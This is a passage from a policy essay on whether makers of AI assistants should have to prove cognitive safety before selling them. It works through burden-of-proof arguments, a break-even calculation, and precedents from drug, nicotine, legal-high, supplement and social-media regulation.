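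The burden of proof also affects how large a study the company wants. In the earlier Astra example, the 95% range ran from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.05 SD. If critics must prove harm, a small study suits OpenAI, because its wide range will usually include zero. If OpenAI must rule out a loss of 0.1 SD, a wide range counts against it, so it has a reason to recruit more people. With nine times as many participants and the same average, the range would run from a loss of about 0.08 SD to a loss of about 0.02 SD. That would rule out a loss of 0.1 SD but also prove a smaller one.

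Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar whom Sunstein cites, accepts that reversing the burden of proof can lead to overregulation, but he supports the reversal because the proponent is best able to produce the information. A company that must prove safety may still be tempted to choose an easy test, stop the trial early or hide a bad result. A reversed burden makes research more likely, but someone still has to check its quality.

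### Learning from products in use

Thierer's main argument for permission is that bans cause losses nobody sees. For example, he writes that rules prohibited commercial use of the internet until 1989, and that in 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send e-mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPAnet. Nobody at the time could have listed the businesses these rules were preventing. People seldom blame regulators for such losses, because they don't miss products they have never seen.

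He also argues that people discover a product's faults mostly by using it. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he warns that rules made in advance can miss harms that no one has thought of. For example, OpenAI estimated from its own ChatGPT usage data that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of an acute crisis. A trial with 1,000 people would probably have included one such user or none.

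But people learn from errors only if someone notices them. A traveller soon finds out that an assistant gave him the wrong train time. He is much less likely to notice his own judgement getting worse, just as the Turkish pupils did not notice that practice with AI had hurt their exam results. Unless somebody tests users without the assistant, its maker may learn nothing about lost skills, even after a billion people have used it for years.

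Thierer also sees permission as a matter of freedom. If an adult would rather not write his own letters, the consequences fall mainly on him, and a regulator who withholds the tool takes away his choice. This is a good argument against banning assistants for adults, but it does not cover a ten-year-old or a clerk whose employer requires him to use one. It also does not excuse OpenAI from running trials, since the results would help the adult choose.

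Defenders of permission can correctly add that no one can prove a product harmless, because no trial can exclude a tiny effect or one that appears after the trial ends. But a maker can show that the average loss on a particular test is smaller than a stated amount, as OpenAI had to do in the example. The number of uses is a bigger difficulty. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from an American think tank, argues that rules designed for earlier kinds of AI suit chatbots badly, and recommends regulating specific applications. OpenAI might be able to show that Astra is safe for students revising for an exam, but not for everything that a billion people do with it. A workable duty to prove safety would therefore have to specify which uses and harms it covers.

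Thierer does allow exceptions, such as a new drug with dangerous side-effects, which he mentioned in an interview with the Manhattan Institute. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he reserves the strictest controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. A slow loss of judgement would meet few of these conditions.

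### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein has a more basic objection to strong precaution. He argues that a rule requiring regulators to prevent every activity that might do harm would also forbid regulation, because regulation carries risks too. Allowing assistants in schools might harm pupils, but keeping them out for a year could deny pupils gains like those in Sierra Leone, so a regulator who took the rule literally could neither allow assistants nor ban them.

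According to Sunstein, people overlook this partly because they mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Parents can more easily picture a child who no longer writes his own essays than one who would have understood fractions with a tutor.

The objection does not apply to the milder versions of the principle, which Sunstein accepts. He suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. By that standard, the evidence on adults justifies research, and the evidence on pupils who hand over their homework to AI probably justifies a public warning as well.

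In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend a stronger version of the principle. He describes the critics' case as a dilemma in which the weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form is incoherent, for the reason Sunstein gives. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only above a fixed threshold of evidence, but Steel answers that the evidence for a precaution's side effects can meet the same threshold. Other defenders would consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent, as when a doctor gives a surgical patient antibiotics against infection without considering resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

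His own solution relies on proportionality, which he turns into a test of consistency. A version of the principle can justify a precaution only if the same version, with the same thresholds, does not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, the less costly is better. For example, a rule that any plausible threat to children's learning justifies action seems to support banning Astra for children. But the ban is itself a plausible threat to children's learning, so it fails the test. A trial in volunteer schools, with teachers in charge, is more likely to pass.

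Steel's test answers the charge of incoherence and makes drastic measures hard to justify on weak evidence, but it does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Steel considers that partly a value judgement, which weighs how bad unnecessary regulation would be against how bad the harm would be. A simple calculation can show how these two considerations affect the strength of evidence required.

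### How likely must harm be before delay is worth it?

The figures in this example are invented. A regulator can let a company sell a new assistant now, or hold it back for a year while a study finds out whether it is harmful. If the assistant is harmless, the average user loses 10 units of benefit from the delay; call this loss B. If it is harmful and sold now, the average user suffers a net loss of 30 units a year until someone detects the harm and it ends; call the total loss L. The regulator thinks the assistant is harmful with probability p.

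Delay costs something only if the assistant is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Selling costs something only if the assistant is harmful, so its expected cost is p × L. The two are equal when

p* = B / (B + L).

The regulator should delay the product if the probability of harm is above p* and let the company sell it if the probability is below p*. If detecting the harm takes four years, L is 120 and p* is 10/130, or about 8%. If it takes one year, L is 30 and p* is 10/40, or 25%.

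| Time until the harm is found and ends | Total loss, L | Break-even probability, p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 | 50% |
| 1 year | 30 | 25% |
| 2 years | 60 | 14% |
| 4 years | 120 | 8% |
| 10 years | 300 | 3% |

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of harm at 10% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. If detection takes four years, both should favour delay, and if it takes one year, both should favour selling. In this example, their disagreement about the chance of harm doesn't affect the decision, which depends on how quickly harm can be detected.

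Reversibility matters in the same way. Suppose the study finds the harm after one year and sales stop, but users' skills take another three years to return and the loss continues at the same rate until then. L is again 120 and the threshold falls back to 8%. This part of the argument from irreversibility is sound, and it makes the missing evidence on recovery important. If people regain their skills within a week of stopping use of the assistant, regulators can wait for proof. But a child who misses the years in which others learn to write an argument may take much longer to catch up.

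The table can also help in choosing a standard of proof. If critics must show that harm is more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, which is right in this example only if the harm is found and ended within four months. If the maker must convince the regulator with 95% certainty that the product is harmless, the threshold is 5%, which is right when detection takes a little over six years.

The calculation supports some of Thierer's exceptions and counts against others. Probable harms have a higher p, and catastrophic or irreversible ones have a higher L, so he is right to treat them more strictly. But people detect immediate and tangible harms soonest, so these need advance control less than slow, hidden harms of the same yearly size. A rule that reserves precaution for visible harm would miss most of what could go wrong with an everyday assistant.

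### When a test is worth paying for

So far the study has cost nothing, and nobody has run one while the assistant was on sale. Suppose now that a one-year study costs 1 unit per user and always gives the right answer, and that without it any harm would take four years to come to light. The regulator has three options, with these expected costs:

- Sell without a study: 120p.
- Sell while the study runs, and stop if it finds harm: 1 + 30p.
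- Hold the assistant back while the study runs: 1 + 10(1 − p).

If the assistant is on sale anyway, the study saves 90p by finding harm three years earlier, so it is worth its cost when p is above 1/90, or about 1.1%. Delaying the sale until the study ends is the better choice only when p is above 25%. Between 1.1% and 25%, it is best to sell the assistant and study it at the same time. The earlier threshold was lower, at 8%, only because nobody was going to look for harm during the first years of sale.

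Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one caught only 60% of harmful assistants, and the rest were discovered after four years, it would save 54p and be worth doing if p were above about 1.9%. False alarms would further reduce its value by taking useful products away.

The cost per user also depends on the number of users. A $50 million trial comes to five cents each for a billion users, but $500 each for a start-up with 100,000. OpenAI could therefore easily meet a requirement that could put a small competitor out of business, which is one of Thierer's objections to advance regulation. A shared or publicly funded trial would reduce the problem.

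A company may not voluntarily run even a cheap test. The 90p saving goes to users, while the company pays for the study and loses sales if the result is bad. Unless the law requires the study or makes the company bear some of the harm, the company can reasonably decide against a test that its users would gladly have paid for.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula needs a single scale for gains and losses, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Someone who thinks an assistant is part of its user's mind may see no harm in lower unaided scores. They would set L close to zero, which puts p* close to 100%, so hardly any evidence could justify a delay. A teacher who regards independent reasoning as the purpose of school would set L very high. More data on test scores would not resolve their disagreement. Averaging across users also hides who gains and who loses. Small benefits to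 millions of people can outweigh one person's psychotic breakdown, and many people would reject the calculation for that reason.

The example also counts only users. If doctors lose skills, their patients bear part of the harm. If voters stop checking what an assistant tells them, everyone living under the government they elect bears part of it too. Suppose each user of a harmful assistant also causes 20 units of harm a year to other people. With four years to detection, L rises from 120 to 200 and the threshold falls from 8% to about 5%. The argument from adult freedom is also weaker here, because these people did not choose the assistant. Other people can also benefit from someone's use of AI, and their gains would raise the threshold.

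The hardest figure to supply is p, because regulators have no long record of similar assistants from which to work out how often one turns out to be harmful. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports that writers generally reserve the principle for cases like this, where no one can assign probabilities. One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, maximin would favour delay whenever detection takes a year or more, however unlikely the harm, because losing 10 units is better than losing 30 or 300. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal Steel discusses, would limit the rule to cases in which a precaution requires only a small sacrifice and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe. Sunstein similarly accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", according to Druzin and colleagues. A gradual loss of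 skill is probably not a catastrophe in this sense, and a year without assistants would not be a small sacrifice.

A regulator who cannot give a single probability of harm may still be able to give a range, such as 2% to 20%. With only that range, she cannot tell whether to delay an assistant that nobody is going to study. If the one-year study is available, selling the assistant while studying it is the best option across the whole range, provided that the company runs the study and someone has the power to stop sales if the study finds harm.

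## What has happened when makers had to prove safety before selling?

American law changed in stages, after people had died, to require safety studies from drug makers and to let a regulator stop sales. Drugs provide the longest record of the benefits and drawbacks of making manufacturers prove safety. Nicotine products and party pills have a shorter record, but unlike prescription drugs, they resemble AI assistants in that people choose them without a doctor.

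### How American drug law moved the burden

In the 1930s an American manufacturer sold Banbar, a mixture that included milk sugar and horsetail, as a cure for diabetes. Insulin was already saving diabetics' lives, but some gave it up for Banbar. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could stop a false claim of a cure only by proving that the seller intended fraud. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, when the FDA tried to prove this, the manufacturer submitted letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of these letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled that he had not meant to defraud anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale.

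In 1937 another company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It sold the liquid without testing it on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Congress responded with the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This gave companies the burden of production, but a company could start selling if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180.

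This was still the rule when an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. In other countries, the drug caused thousands of children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and that officials linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. The 1938 review kept thalidomide off general sale, but the American cases came from a drug still awaiting approval, when the FDA had barely begun to supervise trials.

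The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The company must also provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works. Effectiveness matters for safety because even a harmless mixture, such as Banbar, can kill if people take it instead of insulin.

### What a drug company has to show

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then asks the FDA to let it test the drug on people. Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, often with 300 to 3,000 patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Many people therefore receive the drug only after a few have taken it without serious trouble.

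For decades the FDA usually took "substantial evidence" to mean two trials, each showing a benefit so large that a useless drug would produce it by chance at most one time in 40. A useless drug would therefore pass both trials about one time in 1,600.

The FDA judges safety by weighing a drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use, not by a fixed pass mark, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. The label gives the approved use, the dose and the known dangers. The company may promote the drug only for that use, although doctors may prescribe it for others. After the drug goes on sale, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

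Monitoring after sale is necessary because trials are too small to find rare harms. Suppose n people take a drug and none has a particular reaction. At 95% confidence, the highest rate p compatible with this result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot exclude a rate of one in 1,000, which would be a million people for a product with a billion users.

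Trials can also be too short. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a three-year trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. People on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people on a placebo, and the difference emerged only after 18 months. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

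Vioxx was an extreme case, but regulators often learn of dangers after approval. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, the agency or the maker later issued a serious warning or withdrew the drug. The first warning or withdrawal typically came about four years after approval. Only three drugs left the market, so in most cases monitoring changed how doctors used a drug that was still worth having.

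### What the proof cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drug substances a year in the decade before the amendments, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to predict how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, and concluded that the amendments had cut innovation by more than half. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

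Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments halved the productivity of American research. That is still a large loss, though the estimate assumes that no other difference between the two countries explains the gap.

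Peltzman's count also treated all new drugs alike, when some were useless. He believed that doctors and patients had mostly abandoned useless drugs without the FDA's help. But the amendments made the agency review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. A fall in the number of new drugs may therefore reflect the loss of both cures and useless products like Banbar, and the total does not show how many of each were lost.

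Later research separates the time companies spend testing from the time they wait for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems. So extra reviewers can reduce the harm from delay without weakening the evidence, but a fixed deadline may lead them to approve a drug before they have finished checking it.

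### Nicotine and the 26 million applications

Under the rules in eCFR's *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications*, an American company may not sell a new nicotine product until the FDA issues a marketing order for it. The company must show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". No one expects an e-cigarette to be harmless, so the FDA weighs the benefit to smokers who would switch to it against the harm to people who would otherwise never have used nicotine. Drug approval rarely considers the effects on non-users.

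Dobbins, a consultant who works with the tobacco company Altria, reports in *Suggestions for Improvement of FDA Review of New Tobacco Products* that by mid-2023 the FDA had received more than 26 million applications for new tobacco products and had authorized 23 e-cigarette products. The ratio makes the test look harder than it was, because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength, bottle size and several other properties counts as a separate product. A company selling 20 flavours in five strengths and four sizes would have to submit 400 products. One company applied for about 4.5 million products.

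Dobbins argues more convincingly that the FDA named its concerns without saying what would satisfy them. It did not tell companies how many smokers had to switch or how many teenagers could start. In July 2021 it decided to refuse flavoured e-cigarettes unless the application included randomized trials showing that the flavour helped smokers switch. Dobbins says it had earlier advised companies that they would not need such trials.

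Courts are still arguing about that requirement. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the FDA had unlawfully changed its position, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. In June 2026 one panel of the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld an FDA refusal. In August another panel of the same court ruled that the agency should have let the public comment before it applied the standard, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). The Ninth Circuit sided with the FDA that month, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026). Companies still cannot be sure what they have to prove, ten years after the FDA brought e-cigarettes under its tobacco rules in 2016.

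The number of authorizations has grown slowly. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorized four products from the company Glas and put the total under the current administration at 11. With the 34 it had authorized by the end of 2024, that makes about 45. In August the FDA also cleared an updated Juul device with age verification, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

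Two of the Glas products were the first authorized flavours other than tobacco and menthol. In the company's three-month study, smokers who tried its e-cigarettes were much more likely to quit cigarettes completely, but the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than a tobacco flavour. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that the agency excused Glas from showing an added benefit because young people were unlikely to use the product. Buyers must verify their age with a government ID, and the device works only near the buyer's phone. The decision, which health groups condemned, shows that a company can reduce what it has to prove by changing the product. OpenAI might similarly need less evidence for an assistant that children cannot use to do their homework.

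Meanwhile, many companies sold e-cigarettes without authorization. The Associated Press reported in June 2023, from retail sales data, that American shops were selling more than 9,000 different devices and that unauthorized disposables from China accounted for almost all of the recent growth. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds have complained in court that the FDA takes years longer than the law allows while illegal products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. These companies have an interest in saying this because they compete with the illegal sellers, but the sales data support their claim about illegal products.

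In May 2026 the FDA published guidelines that let companies launch certain nicotine products before it has fully vetted them, and some of its enforcement officials learned of this only the night before, as AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports. Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* describes the lawsuit that followed. The policy was still in force when a manufacturer asked to help defend it, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. The statute is still precautionary, but the FDA's practice for these products is now closer to permissive.

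### New Zealand's legal highs

By 2013 New Zealand shops were selling party pills and synthetic cannabis containing some 200 to 300 unregulated substances. The government could ban a substance after it caused trouble, but manufacturers could quickly change the formula. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 put the onus on industry instead (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2014). A company had to show that its product posed no more than a low risk of harm.

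New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2013) requires the regulator to approve a product if it is satisfied that the risk is low, and to refuse it otherwise. The maker therefore loses when the evidence is balanced, although the Act was not intended to ban these products.

While officials wrote the detailed regulations, some existing products could stay on sale with interim approval. The journalist Russell Brown reports that the number of shops fell from as many as 4,000 to fewer than 170, and the number of products from around 200 to fewer than 50. Severe cases in emergency departments also appeared to fall. But interim approval required little evidence of safety. According to an industry lawyer, the standard was that nothing bad had happened in the three months before the Act, when there was hardly any system for reporting harm. The remaining shops drew crowds of reporters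 and angry neighbours, and in May 2014 Parliament revoked every interim approval.

The same amendment responded to a campaign against testing the drugs on animals. The regulator may now use an overseas animal trial to reject a product, but may not use any animal trial to approve one. Stewart Jessamine, a senior health official, told Brown that no product could get approval at the time without animal tests, because no other accepted test could answer some questions about toxicity. Parliament had left the burden of proof on manufacturers but excluded evidence they needed to meet it.

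The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) concluded that the scheme could not approve anything until alternatives to animal testing became available. The market had gone underground, and officials could no longer monitor what people were taking. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances. The 2014 amendment may not have caused those deaths, since more dangerous drugs had appeared in the meantime and researchers had seen fewer medical emergencies soon after the legal products disappeared.

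The Act remained in force in July 2026. The ministry's website lists no approved products and no applications. According to the site, a product application costs NZ$175,000, plus NZ$88,000 a year after approval, and the first approval would take at least two years. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Psychoactive substance licence applications* lists two universities and a public research institute as the only licence holders. The Borrin Foundation's *Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) describes the law as promising at first but soon "hamstrung to the point of uselessness".

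The fees alone probably don't explain the lack of applications. For five years, the regulator may not use one company's confidential data to approve a competitor's product, so the first successful applicant could have had the legal market to itself. The lawyer Brown interviewed expected such a company to recover its costs quickly. He also thought manufacturers would need some assurance that Parliament would not ban a proven product in the next panic.

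### Memory pills and brain stimulators

American dietary supplements fall under nearly the opposite rule. Since 1994, companies have been able to sell pills for memory or concentration without the FDA's approval, though they must notify the agency before using some new ingredients. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government must prove that the supplement presents a significant or unreasonable risk.

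When a regulator has to prove harm, removing a product can take years. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in slimming pills, in 1997, after reports of strokes and heart attacks, but did not ban it until 2004. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had collected more than 14,000 records of health complaints without telling the agency. In 2005 a federal judge overturned the ban for low doses because the FDA had not proved them dangerous, and an appeals court restored it a year later. Companies have since had to report serious reactions, which gives them less reason to withhold complaints.

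Prevagen, a supplement on sale since 2007, is a case more directly about thinking. Its maker advertised that it improved memory, but in the company's own trial of 218 adults, it did not significantly outperform a placebo across the whole group. The US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New York sued in 2017. A court barred the memory claims at the end of 2024, after 17 years of sales, but did not stop the product from being sold.

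The European Union is much stricter about headsets that pass a weak current or a magnetic field through the skull. Some companies sell them to healthy people who want to concentrate better or play video games faster. EU medical device rules cover these headsets even if the seller makes no medical claim, and in 2022 the European Commission moved them to the highest risk class. An independent body must assess the maker's evidence before sale. The maker must consider psychological risks and long-term cognitive side effects, including a decline in brain regions that the device does not stimulate. The benefit to patients can justify some risk from a medical device, but a headset with no medical purpose must pose no risk or only a very small one.

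A group of brain-stimulation researchers objected in 2023 that the Commission had overstated the dangers. Transitional rules let a headset already lawfully on sale stay on the market until the end of 2029 while its maker runs a clinical study, provided the maker meets earlier deadlines.

The EU already requires makers of consumer brain-stimulation headsets to investigate slow cognitive harm before anyone has proved it. The rule covers products that change brain activity with electrical currents or electromagnetic fields. An AI assistant affects thinking through words, so the rule doesn't require evidence about its long-term cognitive effects, even if it has a billion users and few people own the headsets.

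New Zealand's Act shows how hard it is to define products by their effects instead. It covers any "device, or thing" that can affect a user's mind by any means. That definition alone would include chatbots and novels, but a separate section limits the Act to products that people make, sell or possess mainly for their psychoactive effect. This limit excludes an assistant that people use to write letters, even if it changes how they think.

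### Would this work for an AI assistant?

A law could require premarket approval for everyday AI assistants, whether or not the FDA's existing powers cover any chatbots. But several features of drug approval would be hard to copy.

A drug trial fixes the dose, but a person may ask an assistant one question a week or a hundred a day, and may get anything from hints to full answers. This problem seems manageable, since e-cigarettes have no prescribed dose either and the FDA can still ask how people use them in practice. OpenAI could likewise study ordinary use and report separately on groups it had randomly assigned to different amounts or kinds of help.

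Updates are harder to handle. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a ten-year-old trial can still be useful, but AI models change too fast for that. If every change created a new product, as a new flavour does for e-cigarettes, OpenAI would need a new year-long trial each time. The tobacco rules allow a supplemental application for a modified product, so its maker doesn't have to start again. A law on assistants could do the same, but someone would have to decide which changes matter. A new trial would probably be needed if an assistant switched from giving hints to giving full answers, but not if it only replied faster.

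The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but approving an assistant for one use would not stop people from using it for others. A pupil could revise for an exam with Astra and have it write an essay the same evening. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, in about a fifth of American prescriptions by a 2006 estimate. But a doctor has at least considered the patient, whereas nobody checks how the pupil uses Astra. Approval for a stated use would therefore have little effect without technical limits like the Glas age check.

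Cognitive safety also has no single outcome to measure. A heart drug trial can count deaths, but cognitive safety covers six things, from reasoning to hold on reality. Suppose a law requires a separate pass on all six, and a safe assistant has an 80% chance of passing each trial. If the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Larger trials that raise each chance to 95% would raise its chance of passing all six to 74%. In practice the results would be related, which would improve its chances somewhat, but each added outcome would still make a safe assistant more likely to fail.

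Finally, any rule would have to deal with the assistants that a billion people already use. The tobacco law exempted products on the market on 15 February 2007, so ordinary cigarettes needed no proof, while e-cigarettes, which are probably much less harmful, did. A similar exemption for assistants would protect an existing one that simply gives users answers, while the maker of a new one that teaches them would have to spend a year proving it was safe. A better precedent is the 1962 drug law, under which the FDA reviewed older drugs while they stayed on sale, although the review took more than 20 years.

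### When nobody can meet the burden

A strict burden of proof doesn't have to keep new products off the market. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated the median cost of developing a new drug, including failures, at about $1 billion, yet the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Drug companies know roughly what kind of trial they need and what result will count. E-cigarette companies often didn't, and in New Zealand the law excluded the evidence that a successful application required.

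Suppose a law required OpenAI to show that a year with Astra poses "no more than a low risk" to users' judgement. There is no standard test of everyday judgement and no agreement on how large a loss is acceptable. A regulator who had to refuse whenever she was unsure would therefore refuse every assistant, including one that improved judgement. The law would then be a ban, although its supporters might have voted for it as a safety test. Some people want a ban, but they should have to justify its downsides, which are easy to overlook when the law only requires proof of safety.

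Before passing such a law, lawmakers could check for this problem by applying the proposed test to a product that almost everyone considers acceptable, such as a spelling checker. If its maker could not pass at a reasonable cost, refusing to approve an assistant under the same test would be weak evidence that the assistant is dangerous.

A burden of proof that makers can't meet also may not stop people from using the product. New Zealanders kept buying synthetic cannabis, and American shops filled with unauthorized e-cigarettes. Schools and employers would probably obey a ban on AI assistants, which could keep many children from having AI do their classwork. But people at home could use a foreign service or run a downloaded model on their own computers. The ban would then mainly affect companies like OpenAI, which can run trials and keep records of use, and would send some of their customers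 to suppliers that do neither.

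## What happened when social media was released without such proof?

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and to anyone over 13 in 2006. Its founders didn't need anyone's permission, nor did the companies that later launched Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. This history, which gives the NYU Stern summary *The Uncontrolled Experiment* its title, is the closest thing to a long test of the permissive regime that Thierer favours for AI. After 22 years, researchers still disagree about how much these products harm children, but governments have begun to restrict the products.

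### A tiny correlation and a doubled risk

The best-known evidence that the danger is small is a 2019 study by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, which analysed three surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such surveys in many defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring wellbeing and which other factors they adjust for. One survey allowed hundreds of millions of combinations. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of analyses to see how much these choices affected the result, a method called specification curve analysis. Teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation, about as weak an association as wellbeing had with eating potatoes.

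In his bestseller *The Anxious Generation*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness. He objects to this comparison in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* because it lumps social media together with television and games, and girls with boys. He puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health at 0.15 to 0.20. Squared, that correlation accounts for between 2% and 4% of the variation in mental health.

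*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a much more alarming result from one of the three surveys, Britain's Millennium Cohort Study. In an analysis of 10,904 of its 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Both results can be right, because most depression has other causes and most teenagers are not at either extreme. Social media can therefore account for little of the variation overall while the heaviest users have a much higher risk. Neither result shows that social media caused the depression.

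### What happened when people logged off

Experiments are better at identifying causes. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, raised their reported wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and reduced their knowledge of the news. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped run a later experiment with about 35,000 people. Compared with giving up the same app for one week, giving up Facebook for six weeks improved people's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram for six weeks improved it by 0.04.

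Reviews of smaller trials disagree. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.09 SD, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he included breaks of a day or two, which tend to worsen people's mood, whereas breaks of more than a week improve it by about 0.16 SD. They prefer a review of 32 trials in which depression fell by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD. Their objection is fair, but those 32 trials averaged only about 170 participants, and the much larger experiments found smaller effects. Small trials often appear to show larger effects when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

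A person who quits alone may also miss what her friends are doing online. Haidt and Rausch describe a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month. If most others on campus gave it up too, the average price fell below zero, meaning students would have paid for that to happen. A trial that takes one person at a time off TikTok cannot measure the effect of everyone leaving.

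Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues could compare the mental health of students at colleges that had just received it with that of students at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and more students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. This is some of the best causal evidence available, but it concerns a website for college students, years before TikTok existed.

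Several of these estimates are close to 0.09 SD. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes an argument by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, that many scholars would call an effect of this size trivial, but it could add up to substantial harm across millions of people. For example, if 10% of teenagers score badly enough to count as depressed, and social media worsens everyone's score by 0.09 SD, no individual would notice the change. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the share who count as depressed would rise to about 11.7%. Among the 39 million young American users that Haidt and Rausch assume, that would be about 650,000 more depressed teenagers.

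### Attention and memory

Researchers have studied social media's effects on mood far more than its effects on thinking, although the effects on thinking matter more for the comparison with AI assistants. In 2025 Noah Castelo and colleagues published a trial in which 467 adults agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and texts. Their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Most participants did not keep the block on throughout, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. But the block also removed news, games and shopping, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from avoiding social media.

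Another 2025 study, by Jason Nagata and colleagues, followed 6,554 American children from about age 9 to 13. Those whose social media use grew most scored a few points lower on later tests of reading and memory than those who used little or none. This doesn't show that social media caused the lower scores, because the children chose how much to use it, and those who dislike reading may well spend more time on it.

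TikTok's own staff suspected similar effects. Haidt and Rausch quote an internal research group that linked compulsive use to a loss of analytical skills and memory formation. The group was describing a correlation, and the quotation comes from a lawsuit against the company, so it is weak evidence that TikTok damages memory, though it does more to show that TikTok had a reason to run a proper trial.

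### Which mistake would be worse?

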